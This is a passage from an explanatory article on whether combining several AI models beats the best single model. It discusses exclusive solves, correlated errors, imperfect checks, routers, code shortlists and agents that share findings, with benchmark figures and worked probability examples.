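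Land's puzzle study has the most runs per task. The puzzles come from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule connecting them and applies it to a new grid. Land's system made 8 attempts through text, 10 through images and 11 through code. Of the 130 test grids with a full set of attempts, the system solved two only through text, six only through images and seven only through code.

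These counts are not a fair comparison of the three approaches, because the number of attempts and the mix of models differed. Code had the most attempts and the most exclusive solves, and text had the fewest of both. Total solves also rose with the number of attempts. According to Land's overlap counts, text solved 84 grids, images 88 and code 95. Only the text attempts included Claude Opus 4.5.

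Some individual puzzles provide much stronger evidence. On one grid, seven of the 11 code attempts succeeded, while all 18 text and image attempts failed. The rule involved tracing edges, which is easy to express in code. If the 29 attempts were interchangeable, all seven successes would fall in the code group about once in 4,700 times. Land chose this example from many, but even across 130 grids and three approaches, the chance of any split this extreme would be below 10%.

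On another puzzle, whose rule works like a magnifying glass, seven of ten attempts with images succeeded, compared with one of eight with text and none of 11 with code.

In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent failed 83 of 128 tasks in all eight of its runs. A modified version solved seven of those 83, but in only ten of 664 runs on those tasks. The researchers don't conclude that the modification made the seven tasks solvable, because the original agent might occasionally solve them too.

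*Oracle, will I ever learn?* (2026) tests programs that predict missing links in databases of facts, comparing mixed groups with single-model groups of the same size. Mixed groups covered more than most single-model groups and nearly as much as the best. Mixing was useful mainly because it didn't require finding the best model first.

### Do models make the same mistakes?

Researchers who study *correlated errors* often test whether models give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. In a second dataset of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

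Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often when wrong, even after accounting for shared developers and, in the larger dataset, shared architectures. Goel and colleagues also found that mistakes grow more similar as models become more capable. Their measure adjusts for accuracy, uses the probabilities models assign to each option, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

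These results are only indirect evidence about exclusive solves. Kim and colleagues' main measure covers questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't count questions that only one model got right. Two models could fail on mostly different questions and still choose the same wrong option whenever both failed.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When several models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Yet the best model answered 90.5% of the questions correctly, and at least one model was right on 98.4%. The other models therefore answered more than four-fifths of the questions the best model missed, though some of those correct answers could be lucky guesses.

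Agents are less likely to solve free-form tasks by guessing. Error consistency also suits solve sets better, because a failed repair counts as a failure whether or not another agent made the same mistake.

### Which explanations can the data separate?

Task difficulty clearly explains part of the overlap, since the agents tend to succeed together on tasks that people also find easy. Before any of these agents existed, people estimated how long the SWE-bench Verified tasks would take. The estimates were under 15 minutes for 49% of the 285 tasks that all top ten agents solved, but for only 14% of the 51 tasks that none solved. A third of those 51 had estimates over an hour.

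An exclusive solve can reflect a specialty or greater general ability, and the two are hard to separate. KWBench's eight models range from 30 to 61 passes, so some exclusive solves will come from the stronger models being better overall. The top four systems on CWE-bench are within three points of one another on pass@1, so general ability is a less likely explanation for their exclusive solves.

Separating noise from stable differences takes repeated runs, which CWE-bench and Land's study have and the SWE-bench audit and KWBench's published results lack.

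Scaffolds may account for some of the differences on SWE-bench, where entries vary in both model and scaffold. Only 61 of the 134 entries on SWE-bench Verified name a single model in a usable form. Liu and colleagues compared some combinations and found that, of two scaffolds, the one with the higher total score using Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lower total using GPT-4o, but these totals don't show which tasks each combination solved. KWBench used the same prompts and tools for all its models, so scaffolds can't explain the differences between them, though that set-up may suit some models better than others.

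Rui Liu's study keeps the same strong model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, but changes how it works. Sonnet directing GPT-5-mini solved four tasks that Sonnet missed when working alone, and missed one that Sonnet solved alone. Rui Liu attributes the four additional solves to more systematic exploration of the code. But the two setups disagreed on five of 50 tasks, about the same rate as the two runs of Qwen3.7 Max. Rui Liu also reports that two identical runs of an earlier version solved five and four of ten tasks.

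*Scaling Trajectories for Complex Tasks through Recursive Self-Rewrite* (2026) compares three scaffolds on 2,929 command-line tasks, of which 759 were solved by at least one scaffold. Its coverage figures count every recorded run, and some scaffolds had more runs than others, so the figures mix the effect of the scaffold with the effect of extra attempts.

Shared training data is the explanation with the least direct evidence. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested leading models from four companies on 1,125 research questions. In chemistry and physics, the models' scores rose and fell together across types of problem, with correlations above 0.8. All four models made the same mistake on four of the 22 questions in a set about making porous materials. Song and colleagues think similar training data is a plausible cause.

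Models' errors would also be correlated if some questions were hard for every model, and a tempting wrong option or an incorrect answer key could produce the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed more often when both were wrong, by two percentage points in one dataset and seven in the other. Shared training data could explain this, but models from one company often share other features too. Separating these causes would require training otherwise similar models on different data and running each several times on the same tasks.

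## When can the combined coverage be reached in use?

A user who runs every system in a group gets several answers to each task. To reach the combined coverage, the user has to pick a correct answer to every task that at least one system solved, and for an exclusive solve only one system's answer is correct.

Suppose system A solves 65 of 100 tasks and system B solves 60. They share 45 solves, A has 20 exclusive solves and B has 15, so their combined coverage is 80 tasks. A user runs both systems and keeps one answer per task. Either answer is correct on the 45 shared tasks, but if the user picks the correct answer on only half of the 35 tasks that only one system solves, the total is $45 + 17.5 = 62.5$ tasks, fewer than the 65 that A would have solved alone for less money.

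A coin toss would also be right on half of those 35 tasks, which is why the result is simply the average of 65 and 60. To beat A, the user's picks must gain more of B's exclusive solves than they lose of A's. If the stronger system has $a$ exclusive solves, the weaker has $b$, and the user picks correctly on a share $s$ of them, the combination wins only when

$$s > \frac{a}{a+b}$$

The threshold is 57% in this example. It is 50% for the two SWE-bench leaders, which have 18 exclusive solves each; 62.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on KWBench, which have 35 and 21; and 90% for Codex and CAI in the security study, which have nine and one.

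### With a reliable check

The flags in the security study are a reliable check, and a proof checker such as Lean is similarly reliable in mathematics. Someone can ask ten systems for a proof and keep any that passes, provided the formal statement means what they intended. With checks like these, $s$ is effectively 100%, and anyone who can afford to run every system can reach the union.

A complete test suite would do the same for software, but few users have one. Benchmarks grade repairs with tests written after the bug was fixed, and someone with a new bug doesn't have those tests. According to the audit by Yu and colleagues, even the original SWE-bench Verified tests accepted about 36% of wrong repairs.

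### With a check that makes mistakes

Suppose a system gives a right answer with probability $p$ in each run. The check accepts every right answer, but also accepts a wrong one with probability $f$. The user keeps running the system until the check accepts something. The chance that the accepted answer is right is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}$$

The number of runs doesn't appear in this formula. Extra runs make it more likely that the check accepts an answer, but they don't make the accepted answer more trustworthy. With $p = 10\%$, the outcomes are:

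| Maximum runs | Perfect check: right answer | $f = 10\%$: right answer | $f = 10\%$: wrong answer | $f = 10\%$: nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 9% | 81% |
| 10 | 65% | 46% | 42% | 12% |
| 100 | 100% | 53% | 47% | 0% |

Pass@k approaches 100% on this task, but the user's success rate levels off at 53%. On a task with $p = 1\%$, it levels off at 9%. Most of the coverage added by later runs comes from tasks with such low $p$, so the last solves to join a union are also the hardest to identify.

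Exclusive solves have the same problem. Suppose one of ten systems always solves a task and the other nine always fail. If the check accepts 10% of wrong answers and the user picks at random from the accepted answers, the user gets the right answer 65% of the time. If the check accepts 36% of wrong answers, this falls to 27%.

These calculations assume that the check's errors are independent, but a test suite may work perfectly on one task and be nearly useless on another.

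Shihab and colleagues measured two ways of choosing an answer after running all eight of their small models. One takes the most common answer, and the other uses a verifier to judge the answers.

| Test | Best single model | Most common answer | Verifier's choice | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 87.3% | 85.0% | 89.3% | 97.0% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 65.7% | 62.0% | 62.0% | 93.7% |
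| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 66.0% | 63.5% | 63.0% | 86.0% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 60.7% | 54.0% | 60.7% | 91.3% |

The verifier beat the best single model on one of the four tests, and voting never did. Part of the gap to the union isn't worth trying to close, because it comes from lucky guesses. All the tests except GSM8K are multiple choice with four options, and on those, eight systems guessing independently would have a union of $1 - 0.75^8 = 90\%$.

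GSM8K answers are numbers, so guessing explains little of the combined coverage, but choosing among the models' answers was still difficult. In a separate experiment, Shihab and colleagues combined the best model with two others selected to solve problems it failed. On held-out problems, the added models could have raised the score by 13 percentage points. But taking the most confident model's answer lowered the score by 11 points and took 4.7 times as long.

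### Shortlists of code

A user who can test a few answers needs a good shortlist rather than a single pick. *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair* (Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen, 2025) compared rules for shortlisting ten answers from 100 per problem, ten from each of ten open-weight models. It counted a problem as solved if any shortlisted answer passed the tests.

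These results use CodeBLEU, a measure of how similar two programs are:

| Answers tested | HumanEval-Java (164 bugs) | Defects4J (525 bugs) | LiveCodeBench (454 problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten from the best single model | 122 | 112 | 155 |
| One from each model | 123 | 97 | 169 |
| The ten most similar to the rest | 69 | 25 | 103 |
| Ten chosen to differ from one another | 127 | 164 | 160 |
| All 100 | 141 | 205 | 185 |

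Choosing the most typical answers did very badly. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues call this the "popularity trap", because models often produce similar wrong answers. Redundancy probably explains part of the failure, since ten very similar programs may amount to one idea tested ten times. The result therefore doesn't show that the most typical answer is a bad choice for someone who can test only one.

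Varied shortlists did much better, realising up to 95% of the theoretical potential according to the abstract. That percentage includes problems the best model would have solved alone. The varied shortlists in the table closed 26% of the gap between the best model and the union on HumanEval-Java, 56% on Defects4J and 17% on LiveCodeBench.

The varied shortlist was also chosen from 100 answers, while the best model wrote only ten. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues didn't try shortlisting ten varied answers from 100 that the best model wrote, so the gain could come from having more answers to choose from rather than from using different models.

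Taking five answers from each of two models was often worse than using the better model alone, including for 17 of the 45 possible pairs on Defects4J. Varied shortlists beat the better model for every pair on all three benchmarks, but a user still has to test the shortlisted programs.

Where no test exists, the judge is often another language model. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, asked 11 leading models to sort management research ideas into four tiers by the standing of the journal that published each one. The models averaged 31.1%, against 25% for guessing. A small model trained on past publications reached 59.2%. Journal standing is a rough proxy for quality, and rating ideas isn't the same as choosing between answers to one question. But the result suggests a specially trained judge can be better than a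 more capable general one.

### The best score for each question

Many professional tasks have degrees of success, so the counterpart of the union is the average of the best score any system gets on each question. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 615 questions from business-school cases. A fourth model graded each answer against a checklist based on the instructor's solution and could give partial credit.

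| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 81.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.4% |
| Best of the three on each question | 92.8% |

Patel and colleagues conclude that one model often captures what another misses. But the 92.8% combined coverage is an upper bound found with hindsight, because picking the best answer each time requires grading the answers against the instructor's checklist, which a manager with a new business problem doesn't have.

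Taking the highest of several noisy scores also inflates the result. Suppose three models have the same true score on every question, but their measured scores vary randomly around it, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5.3 points. The highest of the three will average 4.5 points above the true score, about the gain that Patel and colleagues report. The checklists average 13.6 items, so one item is worth about seven points, and random variation of less than one item per answer would be enough to produce that gain.

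The real models aren't equally good, since Gemini scored about seven points below Claude. If only GPT-5.4 and Claude were equally good and Gemini never came first, the standard deviation would have to be about eight points, or just over one item. Each model answered each question once, so the study can't show how much of the gain is luck.

The grading could contribute that much noise. Three people graded the same ten answers using their own checklists. The automated score was within ten points of theirs in 40% of comparisons, and their scores were within ten points of one another in 47%. Some of these differences come from some graders being consistently stricter than others, which wouldn't inflate the maximum.

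A second, independent grading would remove much of the grader's contribution. Researchers could use the first grades to choose the best answer to each question and the second to score those choices. To find out whether a model is reliably better on particular questions, they would also need new answers from every model.

### Choosing a system before running any

A *router* reads the question and sends it to one model, so the others don't have to run. As with logic solvers, a union of single runs overstates what a router can achieve. Chen estimated the size of this overstatement for 11 open-weight models with 30 runs per question. Even a perfect router would have fallen short of the union by 0.4 percentage points on GSM8K, 3.5 on a set of competition mathematics problems and 5.1 on graduate-level science questions.

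Real routers fall much further short. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouterBench*, compared routers on 15 datasets using 20 models of about seven billion parameters each. Shihab and colleagues quote these averages from the benchmark:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random model for each question | 48.8% |
| Best single model | 68.0% |
| Best router | 71.9% |
| Best model for each dataset, chosen with hindsight | 73.1% |
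| Union | 91.6% |

The best router closed 3.9 points of the 23.6-point gap between the best single model and the union. It did slightly worse than using the best model for each dataset, so it may have learned little more than which models are good at mathematics and which are good at code, as Li and colleagues also suspect.

Routers do worst on the questions that give a union its advantage. On 410 questions that at most three of the 20 models answered correctly, two of the leading routers scored only 24.6% and 23.2%. They had learned something, since choosing a model at random would have scored at most 15%.

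Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, found the same pattern across 21 routing methods and five benchmarks. The best routers were 10.6 to 29.4 points below the union, and on average only 0.22 points separated the top five methods. One of the best simply looked up similar past questions and chose the model that had done well on them. Questions that only a few models could answer made up 9% to 43% of each benchmark but accounted for 53% to 81% of the gap.

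Lu and colleagues also checked whether lucky single runs explained the gap. On one benchmark, they ran each model ten times per question and counted the question as solved if most of the model's answers were right. The union fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%, while the best router had scored about 68%. This is good evidence that luck isn't the main cause, though the test is imprecise because a model that is right 60% of the time on a question counts as if it were always right.

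Ten times as many labelled questions, larger models for reading the questions and further fine-tuning raised eight routers' accuracy by an average of only 1.24 points. Shihab and colleagues' best router recovered only 7.5% to 14.4% of the gap on their four tests. They caution that such failures reflect the limits of the routers tested and don't show that the questions lack useful clues. Lu and colleagues suggest giving routers the beginning of each model's answer, which would mean paying to run several models at least partway.

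Routing may be more useful for saving money than for raising accuracy. In a second comparison by Li and colleagues, with 13 leading models, the best router's accuracy was 4% higher than GPT-5's in relative terms, and one router could match GPT-5 at 31.7% lower cost. But OpenRouter's commercial router scored 24.7% below GPT-5, although it chose from a different set of models.

### Two standards for complementarity

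Whether a combination counts as complementary depends on what it has to beat. Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, compares two standards that apply to any group making predictions about the same cases. Let $x_{ij}$ be system $j$'s score on case $i$, and let $T$ be the combination's average score over $n$ cases. In terms of scores, the two standards are

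$$T > \max_j \frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_{ij} \qquad\text{and}\qquad T > \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max_j x_{ij}$$

The condition on the left requires the combination to beat the best fixed system, and the stricter condition on the right requires it to beat the best choice for each case. On the business questions, the thresholds are 88.4% and 92.8%, so a combination that scored 90% would meet only the easier condition.

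Ferrario proves that a method that only picks among existing answers cannot meet the stricter standard, because its score on each case is at most that of the best available answer. For tasks that are either solved or not, the stricter threshold is the union itself, which a perfect selector can equal but not exceed.

Exceeding the combined coverage requires an answer that none of the systems gave. Averaging can produce one. If two forecasts of a quantity are 8 and 12 and the truth is 10, their average is better than either. Averaging doesn't help in this way with the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The outcome counts as 0 or 1, and the average lies between the two predictions, so it is never closer to the truth than the better one.

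Unlike underlying complementarity, neither standard accounts for the number of runs. With a reliable check, two runs of a single system will usually meet the easier standard.

### When systems exchange findings

Systems that share notes or build on one another's answers can solve tasks that none of them would solve alone, so the combined coverage of their separate runs is not an upper limit on what they can solve together. For example, one system might find a security flaw that it can't exploit, while another might know how to exploit the flaw but never find it.

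Merging finished answers may add little. On the business questions, 93.8% of all checklist items were satisfied by at least one of the three models. An answer that combined every correct point would score only slightly above the 92.8% achieved by picking the best answer to each question, though the two averages weight the questions differently. A larger gain would require the models to develop points that none of the original answers contained.

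In *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) arranged models in layers, with each model receiving all the answers from the previous layer. A group of open-source models scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4 Omni. The group produced many answers before giving its final one, so its higher score could come from mixing models, from the extra attempts, or from both.

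*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) compared combining answers from different models with combining several answers from one strong model. The single-model approach did better on many popular benchmarks, particularly when the models in the mixture varied in quality, though mixing could help in some situations. Combining answers can therefore be useful even when they all come from the same model.

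A study of cooperation can separate these effects by comparing four groups with the same number of runs and the same spending:

| | No exchange | Exchange |
|---|---|---|
| **Copies of the best system** | Repeated runs | Copies that share findings |
| **Different systems** | A mix of separate runs | A mix that shares findings |

Comparing the columns shows how much sharing adds, and comparing the rows shows how much using different systems adds. If sharing helps different systems more than it helps copies, the systems probably have something to learn from one another. The security study's shared-notes campaign had no such control group.

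Researchers need to repeat the whole campaign, not just individual runs, because once systems share notes, one system's mistake can mislead the others. Four cooperating runs on a task are therefore not four independent results. Transcripts can show whether a successful system used another's finding, but only the control group can show how often that system would have succeeded without the finding.
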